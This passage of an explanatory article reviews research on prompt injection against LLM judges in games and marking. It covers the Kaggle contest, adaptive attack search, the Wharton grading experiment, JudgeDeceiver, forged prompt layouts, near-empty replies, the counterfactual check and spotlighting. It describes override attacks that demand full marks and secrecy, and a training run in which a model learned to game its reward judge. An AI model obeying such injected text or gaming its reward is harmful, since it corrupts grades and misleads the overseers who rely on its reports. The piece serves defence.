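| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 71% | 12% | 79% |

Mistral accepted nearly everything, so a player would have no reason to trick it. When the question was how a forgetful baker could keep to an energy schedule, it judged the answer "The best baking is the one made with love" a success in 15 of 20 verdicts.

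Even Phi-4, the most accurate of the five, accepted "Play acoustic guitar" in all 20 runs. The character had asked which evening activities the household could move to the sunny hours, when its solar panels produce more power than it uses. In one approving reply in the paper, the reason given is that an electric guitar would need more energy, which the player had not said.

Qwen accepted almost no bad answers, but it also rejected nearly half of the good ones. In all 20 runs, it rejected an offer to let the baker use the player's oven during the player's energy slot. The reason given in one reply was that the baker needed to bake the cake immediately.

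The prompt may have caused some of these refusals. It asks for a solution that works "pro-socially and effectively", but the researchers also counted an answer as good if it had only one of those qualities. One answer at each level had both. If the paper lists its good answers in the order it describes them, Qwen accepted all three of those answers in all 60 runs. A developer who saw only the overall figure might replace the model instead of correcting the prompt.

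Isaza-Giraldo and colleagues suggest combining Qwen and Phi-4. By their published counts, a game that accepted an answer whenever either model did would let through 84% of the good answers and 14% of the bad ones. If it required both models to accept it, it would let through none of the bad answers but only 40% of the good ones. The lenient rule would be better for honest players, but it would also help cheats, who would have to fool only one model.

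## Essays scored by a model: the Kaggle contest and the Wharton experiment

A developer who does not trust one model judge can combine the scores of several. "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All" (LLM stands for large language model), a contest on the data-science competition website Kaggle, tested how well such a panel resists attempts to mislead it. Entrants submitted short essays, and several model judges scored each one. The essays that caused the most disagreement among the judges did best.

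### The essay that split the panel

The Kaggle contest was designed to test whether an entrant could push one judge's score far above the panel's consensus. The ideal essay got a very high score from one judge and a very low score from another. An essay with top marks from every judge, which is what a cheating student wants, would have shown no disagreement.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, examined the leading entries. The winner, which scored 30.010 on the contest's own scale, barely resembled an essay. It opened with a string of long, rare words, followed by an order to skip the evaluation and return a particular score, partly formatted like computer code. Nearly all the other successful entries also contained an explicit order. Many used special characters or code blocks to separate the order from the essay, and some presented it as a message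 from the system.

Maloyan and Namiot suggest that the rare words overloaded the judges and made them more likely to obey. In their own later tests, however, an order preceded by rare words worked less often than a plain order on all five models they tried. The two different scores mentioned in the winning entry's order may have mattered more. Two judges could both follow part of the order and still disagree, which the contest rewarded.

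The contest shows that judges on the same panel can react very differently to the same text. The analysis covers only the leading entries, so it doesn't show how often such essays fail. Maloyan and Namiot ran an experiment to measure that.

### Four attacks on five judges

They took 50 items from each of four tasks: judging answers to general questions, judging answers to search queries, comparing answers from MT-Bench (a standard set of varied questions for testing models) and reviewing code. None of the tasks was essay marking. For each item, they recorded the judge's normal output, added an attack and looked for a change. The attacks came from four families:

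- A plain order tells the judge which score to give.
- A rare-word attack puts a string of uncommon words before the order, like the winning Kaggle entry.
- Misdirection begins with material that looks relevant to the task, then breaks the pattern of the text and gives the order.
- Adaptive search uses a program that writes many versions of an attack, tries them on the judge and develops the most successful ones further.

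The search for each attack tests 50 versions in each of 20 rounds, which takes 1,000 calls to the model, according to Maloyan's doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which restates the results.

| Judge | Plain order | Rare words | Misdirection | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
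| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Adaptive search was the most successful attack on every model except Llama-3.2-3B, where the plain order succeeded slightly more often. The two proprietary models, GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus, resisted attacks better than the three open ones, but the plain order still worked on both about 30% of the time. Larger open models were not always more resistant. Llama-3.2-3B resisted three of the four attacks better than Gemma-3-27B, which has nine times as many parameters.

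Success rates also depended on the task. A plain order succeeded in 63% of attempts on general questions and 61% on search queries, but 43% on MT-Bench and 39% on code review. Adaptive search narrowed the gap, with rates of 69%, 67%, 54% and 52% in the same order. Maloyan and Namiot think preference judgments are easier to sway because they are more subjective. If so, a judge that scores essay style is easier to sway than one that checks whether a program works.

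### What the success rates include

These rates probably overestimate what a player or student could achieve. Maloyan and Namiot counted an attack as successful if it changed a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. Their definition includes changes in either direction, so an attack that lowered the attacker's own score by two points would also count.

The verdict is what counts in a game or exam with a pass mark, and it changed less often than the attacks succeeded. For Gemma-3-4B, adaptive search succeeded in 73.8% of attempts but changed the verdict in at most 35.6%. For Claude-3-Opus, the figures were 42.9% and at most 24.1%.

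The experiment also included attackers who could alter the judge's instructions, which a player cannot normally do. Attacks through the submitted text alone succeeded less often, at 42% for the plain order, 36% for rare words, 49% for misdirection and 53% for adaptive search, averaged over all models and tasks. Attacks on the judge's instructions succeeded 59%, 47%, 62% and 69% of the time, in the same order. For each attack family, the average of the rates in the table falls between the family's two figures, so the table probably mixes both kinds of attacker.

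Each rate in the table should come from 200 attempts and so be a multiple of half a percentage point, but 16 of the 20 rates are not. No whole number of successes out of 200 gives 73.8%, for example. The average over models should also equal the average over tasks, but the two differ by one or two points for each family. Dropped trials might explain both discrepancies. The thesis reports the same rates with wider margins of error (6.1 percentage points instead of 4.9 for the 73.8% rate). The discrepancies don't undermine the large differences, such as the one between Gemma and Claude, but the rates are not reliable to a tenth of a percentage point.

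### Filters and committees

Maloyan and Namiot tried three ways to catch an attack before it reaches the judge. The first used a small model to flag text with unusually high or low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The second searched for typical attack phrases and removed them. The third was a classifier trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts.

Attacks from the adaptive search got past the perplexity check 58% of the time, the phrase filter 64% and the classifier 68%. With all three in place, 42% still got through, compared with 19% of plain orders. These results cover only attacks, so they don't show how many honest submissions the filters would block. An essay about prompt injection would probably contain several of the phrases the phrase filter removes.

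The 2025 paper calls these figures evasion rates, meaning the share of attacks that the filter missed. The thesis calls the same figures attack success rates. The two rates differ because an attack that gets past a filter still has to work on the judge. The paper's label is more plausible. Adaptive search succeeded in about 59% of attempts on average with no defence, so a success rate of 68% behind a classifier would mean the classifier helped the attacker. If evasion and success were independent, an attack would get past all three filters and also change the judge's output about 25% of the time.

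Committees of judge models resisted attacks better than filters did. A committee took the majority vote on verdicts and the median of numerical scores, and it needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision. Adaptive search attacks succeeded in 47.6% of attempts against three models with the same architecture. Against committees with mixed architectures, they succeeded in 39.4% of attempts with three models, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven.

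The thesis compares the 19.3% with the 73.8% for Gemma-3-4B alone, the weakest judge in the study. A developer using Gemma-3-4B could have got most of the benefit of a mixed committee of three by switching to Claude-3-Opus alone, against which 42.9% of attacks succeeded. The larger committees improved on any single model but needed five or seven times as much computation.

It is not obvious why the committees did so well. The Condorcet jury theorem says that when members err independently, enlarging a committee makes its majority vote more reliable if every member is right more than half the time, and less reliable if every member is right less than half the time. Under adaptive search, only GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus were right more than half the time. Maloyan therefore does not rely on the theorem, and instead proposes that models with different architectures make different mistakes, so text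 tuned to one judge often fails on the others.

This can only be part of the explanation. If the five tested models formed a committee, and the adaptive attack succeeded against each independently at the rate in the table, it would succeed against a majority about 66% of the time. That estimate is too high, since one text can't be tuned to five judges at once. Attacks from the adaptive search transferred from one open model to another 58% of the time, and from an open model to a proprietary one 35% of the time. At those rates, an attack tuned to Gemma-3-4B would still succeed against a majority about 54% of the time, twice the reported 26.8%.

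The 60% rule and stronger committee members could each account for some of the difference. Maloyan and Namiot describe the committees only as varied combinations of model sizes and architectures, and a committee of seven must have included at least two models from outside the main test. Until someone repeats the experiment with named members, the safest conclusion is that a mixed committee helps by an uncertain amount.

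Disagreement within a committee can also help catch attacks. The Kaggle contest's best entries were, by design, the ones on which the judges disagreed most. A developer who sends any text with widely differing scores to a human marker would catch entries of that kind. This check would miss an attack that works equally well on every judge.

### Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons

Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that absolute scores, which a judge gives to one text at a time, were much easier to inflate than the results of pairwise comparisons. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues describe that experiment in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 45 publications selected from 863.

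Raina and colleagues looked for universal phrases, short strings of words that raise the score of any text they are added to. Their program built each phrase one word at a time, keeping the word that most increased the scores given by a small open model, FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters. Phrases as short as four words then led larger models, including Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, to give top marks regardless of the quality of the text. Writing the phrases required no access to those larger models.

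A universal phrase can manipulate an absolute score more easily than a pairwise comparison, because it only has to raise one number. In a comparison, it has to make the judge answer "the first" when it is attached to the first text and "the second" when it is attached to the second. Words that make one answer more likely tend to make the other less likely.

This explanation applies to a fixed phrase that an attacker reuses everywhere, and it doesn't mean pairwise judges are safe in general. Also in 2024, Shi and colleagues published JudgeDeceiver, an attack in which a program optimises the text to win wherever it appears in the judge's list of candidates. Al Masoud and colleagues report average success rates of 89% to 99% on four open models, compared with about 40% for the best hand-written attack. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet in 88% of attempts and on GPT-4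 in 79%. So an attacker may be able to prepare the text on a downloaded model and use it against a commercial one.

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, found much lower rates for pairwise judging. They used two small open models as judges, added text to one of two answers, and counted only verdicts that changed in that answer's favour.

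| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful attacks with the tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Hand-written persuasion | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised to improve the judge's stated reasons | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised to change the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The random text is a useful control because it shows that length alone almost never changed the verdict. Optimised text did about six times as well as hand-written text. Optimising it required the probabilities the judge assigned to possible outputs, which players of an online game don't usually see.

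JudgeDeceiver succeeded only 23% or 24% of the time here, far below the 89% to 99% in the survey, and the difference is too large to be chance. The 2025 test may have used a weaker version, because Maloyan and colleagues describe universal templates that need no access to a model's internals, while Al Masoud and colleagues describe text optimised with that access. Maloyan and colleagues also did not swap the order of the answers, so a judge's preference for one position could have affected all their rates.

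Pairwise comparison has kept its advantage against crude attacks and reused phrases, but not against text optimised for comparisons. It is also awkward in a single-player game, where there is no second text. The developer could supply a reference answer and ask the model which is better, but that sets the pass mark at the quality of the reference. In a contest between people, someone who successfully attacks a pairwise judge takes a win from a particular rival.

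The survey suggests that the wording of the judge's own prompt can matter as much as the scoring format. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 judges and found that this wording could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Like Maloyan and Namiot, they also found that the task matters; translation was easier to attack than mathematical reasoning. Ordinary attacks failed against PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba, but combining optimised text with long irrelevant padding raised its scores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

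The most effective defences in that study were a model that screens for attacks and a method that splits the text into unusual tokens, to disrupt wording that depends on the usual ones. The screening model adds to the cost, and the unusual tokens make the judge worse at marking honest text. An attack does not need to contain persuasion or orders, since some answers with no content also pass.

### The Wharton experiment

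In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether simple attacks would work on newer models in ordinary academic marking. They used 144 papers. Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science from a University of Michigan collection. The other half were much longer professional research papers, drawn at random from the top 10,000 on SSRN, a site where academics share their work.

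Each model gave every paper 0, 1 or 2 points each for clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and quality of writing, for a total of up to 10. The researchers anchored the marks towards the middle of the scale, because an attack could not have raised the score of a paper that already had a 10.

The experiment tested two attacks, both asking for full marks regardless of the paper's quality. The concise one was a single sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The verbose one was a long paragraph that claimed authority over all other instructions, demanded a perfect score on every criterion and asked the model not to mention the message. Each attack appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, which made six conditions. A seventh, the control, left the paper unchanged.

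The graders were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, two configurations of GPT-5.2 (one with step-by-step reasoning turned off and one with a little reasoning) and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini. Each grader marked every paper ten times in every condition. Wanjura and colleagues report roughly 40,000 gradings, which matches the 40,320 for the four newer configurations. GPT-4o mini adds about 10,000.

On average, the attacks raised the marks of the newer models by about 2.6 percentage points, or a quarter of a point out of 10. This was statistically significant, but few students would notice it. The average hides large differences between models:

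| Grader | Effect of the attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to zero, with a small rise for the verbose attack at the end |
| GPT-5.2, both configurations | Small rises in some conditions |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 percentage points on the longer papers when the attack came at the beginning or in the middle, none at the end |
| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 percentage points on average, and most for the verbose attack at the end |

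For Gemini 3 Pro, 10 percentage points is a full point out of 10, enough to turn a narrow fail into a pass. This came from the verbose attack, which had more than twice the effect of the concise one across the newer models and up to six times as much on GPT-4o mini.

Attacks placed where they worked best on GPT-4o mini failed against Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who tested Gemini 3 Pro only by adding text at the end of a paper would have found it completely resistant. Longer papers gave no protection either. Gemini did worse on the longer set, where the attack made up a smaller share of the text.

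The graders' output almost never mentioned an attack. The newer models' output did so in 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini's never did. The rate was 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, which the attacks hardly affected, and just under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The absence of a warning is therefore no evidence that a paper contains no attack, and a developer who wants to know about attempts needs a separate check. For high-stakes marking, Wanjura and colleagues recommend having a model review the transcripts, though that model would also be reading untrusted text.

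The models mentioned the concise attack more often (2.3%) than the verbose one (0.6%). The verbose attack asked the models not to mention it, so some may have followed that instruction while ignoring the one about marks. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two attacks also differed in length and tone. Position had a bigger effect. The models mentioned 4.1% of attacks in the middle of a paper and 0.1% of those at either end, perhaps because an instruction looks more out of place when it interrupts an argument.

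GPT-4o mini, the model most easily influenced by injected text, also extracted the final mark from each grader's written response. It read only the response, not the paper, so the risk was small, but a grader that quoted the attack would have passed it on. Asking the graders for a mark in a fixed format would have let ordinary code extract it.

Wanjura and colleagues tested only these two attacks, both in plain text and neither adjusted to a particular model. They warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. In their experiment, the leading models of late 2025 mostly resisted the sort of sentence a student might copy from social media, but the experiment did not include an attacker who could submit a paper a hundred times and see how the mark changed.

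### Why the studies disagree

A plain order succeeded on Claude-3-Opus about 30% of the time in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, while similar orders had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 at Wharton. Three differences between the studies explain most of this contrast, and the age of the models is probably the most important. GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus are much older than the main Wharton graders, and developers have since trained their models to resist instructions in the material they process. The Wharton results support this explanation, because the same simple attacks on the same papers had a large effect on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and almost none on Claude Opus 4.5. The scoring format can't explain the newer models' resistance, because the Wharton graders gave absolute marks, which Raina and colleagues found easier to inflate.

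The studies also measured different things. Maloyan and Namiot counted how often a score moved by two points or more, while Wanjura and colleagues averaged the change over all gradings. GPT-4o mini's average rise of nearly 20 percentage points is almost two points out of 10, so a large share of its gradings would probably have counted as successes in the earlier study. For the newer models, the average rise was about 0.26 points out of 10, which is what would result if about one grading in eight rose by two points and the rest did not change. The gap between the two generations of models is therefore real, but smaller than a comparison of 30% with 2.6% suggests.

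Some of the changes in the earlier study may not have been caused by an attack. According to the 2025 paper, GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus ran on their default settings, under which a model can give the same text different scores. But according to the thesis, all the models ran on settings that remove most of this variation. Wanjura and colleagues allowed for such variation by marking every paper ten times, with and without an attack.

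Differences in how success was measured also help explain why two earlier studies, from overlapping teams in the same year, reported such different rates. A plain order succeeded on Llama-3.2-3B in 60% of attempts, but hand-written persuasion succeeded on two other models of the same size in only 5%. The 5% comes from pairwise judging, where only a change in the attacker's favour counted. The 60% includes changes in absolute scores and attacks on the judge's own instructions, so neither rate means much without its definition of success.

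The attackers' effort is the hardest difference to allow for. Adaptive search raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 32% to 46%, and optimisation raised the rate in the pairwise test from 5% to more than 30%. Extra effort therefore helped most where simple attacks rarely worked, which was also the case for most of the Wharton graders. Nobody in these studies ran an adaptive search against those graders, so a developer who expects determined players should not take reassurance from the low success rates of simple attacks on them.

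A game that shows a score after each attempt suits adaptive search, which needs only the judge's output. A thousand attempts is a lot for one person but not for a script, and the players of Freysa collectively made 482 while paying for each one. Limiting attempts, or showing only pass or fail instead of an exact score, would slow the search. A student who submits one essay at the end of term gets no feedback, so the Wharton results are a better guide to that case.

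### Court filings in 2026

In 2026 a US court sanctioned a litigant for an attempted prompt injection in a filing, and lawyers in Brazil were fined for a similar attempt. A person decided these cases, so the text could at most have influenced a model that someone was using for help. The text also stayed in the record as evidence against the people who had filed it. Most game operators can't punish attempts this way, because they know players only by account name and a player can easily open another account.

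## Wrong or empty answers that a model marks as correct

Most quiz questions have a single right answer, so a developer can put it in the prompt and ask the model judge only whether the player's answer agrees with it. Judges do this fairly well on ordinary answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 71 errors in 624 answers graded this way. In 66 of those errors, the judge rejected a correct answer, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. In the other five, it accepted a wrong answer.

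Everyone in that sample was at least trying to answer the question. Judges do much worse on submissions that contain no answer at all.

### Blind attacks

Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, define a blind attack as a way of turning a question into a submission whose verdict does not depend on the true answer. For a question q, a submission s and any two possible true answers a₁ and a₂, the chance of a pass is the same:

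P(pass | q, s, a₁) = P(pass | q, s, a₂)

An instruction to pass the submission is a blind attack if the judge model follows it regardless of the true answer. A lucky guess is not a blind attack, because it would have failed if the true answer had been different.

In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that recent models mostly resisted direct orders, so they tested a less obvious attack, in which the attacker slightly rewords the question and submits it as the answer.

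### Grading against a false answer

Their defence, the counterfactual check, grades a submission a second time against an answer that is deliberately wrong:

1. Before the quiz, the developer has a model write a false answer to each question, unrelated to the true one.
2. The judge compares the player's submission with the true answer. If the submission fails, it is wrong and the grading ends.
3. If it passes, the judge grades it again in a separate call. This time the prompt gives the false answer and insists that it is the only correct one.
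4. If the submission fails the second grading, the program accepts it as correct. If it passes both, the program reports an attack.

Suppose the question is which city the Rijksmuseum is in. The true answer is Amsterdam, and the false one is "teapot".

| Submission | Graded against "Amsterdam" | Graded against "teapot" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct: a sentence naming Amsterdam | Pass | Fail | Correct |
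| Honest and wrong: names Rotterdam | Fail | Not needed | Wrong |
| Blind: asks the question again in other words | Pass | Pass | Attack |

The correct answer passes because it matches the true answer, so it fails when the developer replaces the true answer with a different one. The reworded question, submitted as an answer, matches neither, so whatever led the model to accept it the first time should lead the model to accept it again.

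Liu and colleagues tested the check on 600 questions, 100 from each of six public collections that include school mathematics, trivia and common misconceptions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and a reworded question. Seven models then served as judges.

| Judge | Reworded questions accepted, one grading | Reworded questions accepted, with the check | Correct answers accepted, one grading | Correct answers accepted, with the check |
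|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 0.2% | 97.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21.2% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 80.2% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 77.7% | 44.2% | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 87.2% | 5.5% | 89.3% | 20.2% |

With a single grading, GPT-4o passed 7 of the 600 ordinary wrong answers but 575 of the 600 reworded questions. The check stopped nearly all of these attacks on the three strongest judges, with little or no harm to honest players. It was much less useful on weaker models. Llama 3.1 reported most of the correct answers as attacks, and Mistral still accepted 44% of the reworded questions. Liu and colleagues explain that weaker models fail in this way because they have difficulty recognising a paraphrase and treating a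 false answer as true when told to.

The wording of the prompts probably exaggerates both how well the attacks work and how much the second grading helps. Under the first prompt, the judge is to pass a submission that "aligns with the question" and fail one that states a different answer. A reworded question aligns with the question and states no answer, so a judge that follows this prompt literally should pass it. This may be why o1 accepted more of the attacks than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Instructing the judge to pass only submissions that state the true answer might have stopped many of the attacks without a second grading.

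The second prompt tells the judge to pass a rephrased question, so it practically describes the attack it is meant to detect. The high detection rates therefore apply to rephrased questions and may not hold for other blind attacks.

### What the check costs and misses

The second grading at most doubles the number of calls to the judge, because only submissions that pass the first grading need it. A quiz with 1,000 submissions and 400 passes needs 1,400 calls. The developer can write the false answers once and reuse them. Liu and colleagues suggest grading against several false answers in case one resembles the true answer, but each extra one adds a call for every submission that passed the first grading.

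The check works best on attacks that nearly always succeed. An attack gets through when it passes the first grading and fails the second. If it passes each grading independently with probability p, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is about 2% for an attack that works 98% of the time and 25% for one that works half the time.

A player who knows part of the answer is harder to guard against. Liu and colleagues leave out attackers who know the answer, because they could just submit it, but this reasoning does not cover someone who knows half of it. The marking guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) tell human markers to reject "December" when the answer is "December 20". If a lenient judge passes "December" anyway, it will still fail "December" when the reference answer is "teapot", so the program will accept the answer as correct. The check cannot detect this error because the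 verdict did depend on the true answer.

The second grading also requires the judge to follow an answer that contradicts its training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges false reference answers and found that many disregarded them. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was a random wrong answer. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points. In the counterfactual check, a judge that ignored the false answer would pass an honest player's correct answer both times, and the check would wrongly report an attack.

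This evidence applies only partly, because accuracy fell most when the submission matched the false reference, and an honest player will hardly ever answer "teapot". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o reported 19 of the 600 correct answers as attacks, or about 3%. Even that rate is too high for automatic penalties, because in a quiz with 1,000 correct answers and ten attacks, about 32 reports would concern honest players and only nine or ten would concern attackers.

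### A constant reply that beat real models

Some replies score well even though they ignore the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text to every instruction, on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compares each model's replies with those of a reference model. The null model won 76.9% of the comparisons, or 86.5% after the benchmark's length adjustment, which favoured its short reply. The best verified real model at the time had an adjusted win rate of 57.5%.

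The winning text had no useful content, but it imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, with an instruction to ignore the real replies and an empty comparison in their place. This forged layout won 76.8% of the time by itself, and 86.5% with a prefix found by automated search. Zheng and colleagues also tried constant replies that contained only self-praise or an instruction to choose them, and the examples they print won less than 1% of the time. The high win rates are therefore evidence about forged structure and do not show that a judge will reward a reply with no instruction in it.

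Zheng and colleagues tested two defenses. The first was to publish only paraphrases of the judge's prompt and keep the real one secret. The researchers ran their search on the paraphrases, with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) as the judge, and the resulting text still had an adjusted win rate of 92.1% under the real prompt. The second was a perplexity filter, set so that it would never block the reference model's replies. It did not reliably catch the forged layout. The researchers concluded that benchmarks needed stronger protection, but they did not have a working defense to offer.

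### Replies with almost nothing in them

The clearest evidence that an attack needs no instruction comes from a failed training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A small model was being trained to answer questions, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded each reply that it judged to agree with a reference answer. During training, the small model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. In a later test on 5,000 questions, 94% of its replies consisted of the same two-word heading, which introduced reasoning but had none after it. The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct.

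Nobody had told the small model to cheat. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and the heading earned one.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty replies. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers that introduce a solution without giving one, including the same word in four languages. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. The judge always saw the reference answer, and any reply it marked as correct was an error because none of the ten contained an answer.

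| Judge | Near-empty replies passed, average | Highest rate for one reply on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The proprietary models did much better on average, but each had a serious weakness. Claude 4 Sonnet marked a blank space as correct on 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics collection. A player could discover this weakness accidentally by pressing Enter before typing an answer.

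Loose instructions might explain the passes for the reworded questions, but they cannot explain these, because Zhao and colleagues told the general-purpose judges to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The usual comparison with human markers would not have revealed the problem either. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), but it passed two thirds of the near-empty replies.

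### Why a judge might pass a blank

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that model judges often lean towards confirming answers and recognise correct answers better than incorrect ones. This tendency alone doesn't explain why blank answers were marked as correct, because the judges that compared ordinary answers with a reference were mostly too strict.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the player's reply. They saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this occasionally. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge with only the reply and the reference, and nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average pass rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On a collection of general reasoning questions, it fell only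 from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete at best. Removing the question is also risky where the judge needs it to interpret the answer.

If the explanation is right, the counterfactual check would miss these replies. A judge that compares its own solution with the reference will find a match when the reference is "Amsterdam" and a mismatch when it is "teapot", so a blank reply would pass the first grading and fail the second, just as a correct answer would. The blank would not be a blind attack by Liu and colleagues' definition, because the verdict depends on the true answer although the player's reply does not. Their experiment did not include blank replies.

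Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the average pass rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues mainly addressed the problem by training judges on examples of it. They had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, marked 0.1% of the near-empty replies as correct on average and 2.9% at worst, and it agreed with human markers as well as GPT-4o did. The added examples included none of the ten test replies.

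Much of the improvement came from the ordinary graded answers. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on those 160,000 answers alone, passed 1.1% on average, down from 12.6% for the untrained model. The added examples had a larger effect on the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later found gaps in the repair by using a program to search for new short replies among text that judge models are likely to produce. In each of four collections, a repaired judge accepted at least one new reply for between 2% and 10% of the questions, compared with almost none for the original ten replies. These rates overstate the danger from a single attempt, because they count a question if any reply in a large pool succeeds. When the researchers added the new text to a wrong solution instead of submitting it alone, the repaired judge never marked the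 solution as correct.

Li, Wu and Liu also retrained judges on the bad replies they had found that judges marked as correct. Before retraining, Omni-Judge, a model built to grade mathematics, accepted at least one reply from a separate set of these on about 30% of the questions. The best version of the retraining cut this to 10%. They then repeated the kind of training run in which Zhao and colleagues had discovered the problem. With an ordinary Qwen3-30B judge, 8 of 20 runs collapsed into worthless replies that the judge rewarded, compared with none of 20 with the retrained judge. Retraining therefore seems well worth doing for a developer who controls the judge model, although some bad replies are still marked as correct.

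### Filters that look for commands

A filter that searches submissions for commands will find none in a blank space, a heading or a reworded question. Looking for suspicious formatting helps with only some judges. Li, Wu and Liu removed every reply that contained a special symbol, a role marker, a verdict word or a phrase introducing an answer. This reduced the share of questions on which at least one reply was marked correct from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B marked one everyday word as correct on at least half of the questions in each collection they tried. A perplexity filter would probably miss such replies too, because a language model would assign them a high probability.

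Stricter filters also block honest players, which Maloyan and Namiot's tests did not measure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on translations in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Two perplexity filters let through only 43% and 40% of honest submissions, and a model asked to spot attacks let through 67%. With each of these defences, 22% to 28% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 60% without one.

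When a reply has no content, requiring an answer is easier than recognising an attack. Code can reject an empty box, and it can check short answers for an exact match before calling any model. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a grader for search questions that works this way. An exact match passes immediately, and any other reply goes to the judge only if the program could extract an answer from it. A reply that is only a heading should therefore never reach the judge, although a wrong answer still can.

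The developer can test the judge before the quiz opens by submitting a blank answer, a punctuation mark and a copy of the question for every item. None of these should pass, so the test needs no human marker.

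## Telling the model which text is data: marking and training

Code can reject a blank reply, but most player text has to reach the model, which has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Researchers have tried to approximate one, most simply by labeling the player's words inside the prompt. More thorough methods retrain the model to ignore instructions that appear in a particular part of the input.

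### Marking the player's words

In March 2024 researchers at Microsoft described three ways of marking untrusted text, under the name "spotlighting". Suppose a player of the cellar game types "I climb the rope." The model would receive one of these:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `I climb the rope.` |
| Delimiting | `<plan>I climb the rope.</plan>` |
| Datamarking | `I^climb^the^rope.` |
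| Encoding (Base64) | `SSBjbGltYiB0aGUgcm9wZS4=` |

In each case the developer's instructions also explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Delimiting puts a tag before and after the text. It has the same weakness as the careless database command, where the visitor typed a quotation mark to end the name early. A player who types the closing tag halfway through a plan makes the rest look as if it came from the developer. The program can delete the tag from whatever the player types, or pick a new random tag for every request, and either prevents an exact copy. But a model does not process tags by a fixed rule, as a database does with quotation marks, so a rough imitation of the tag may still work. Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely more on style than on markers supports this.

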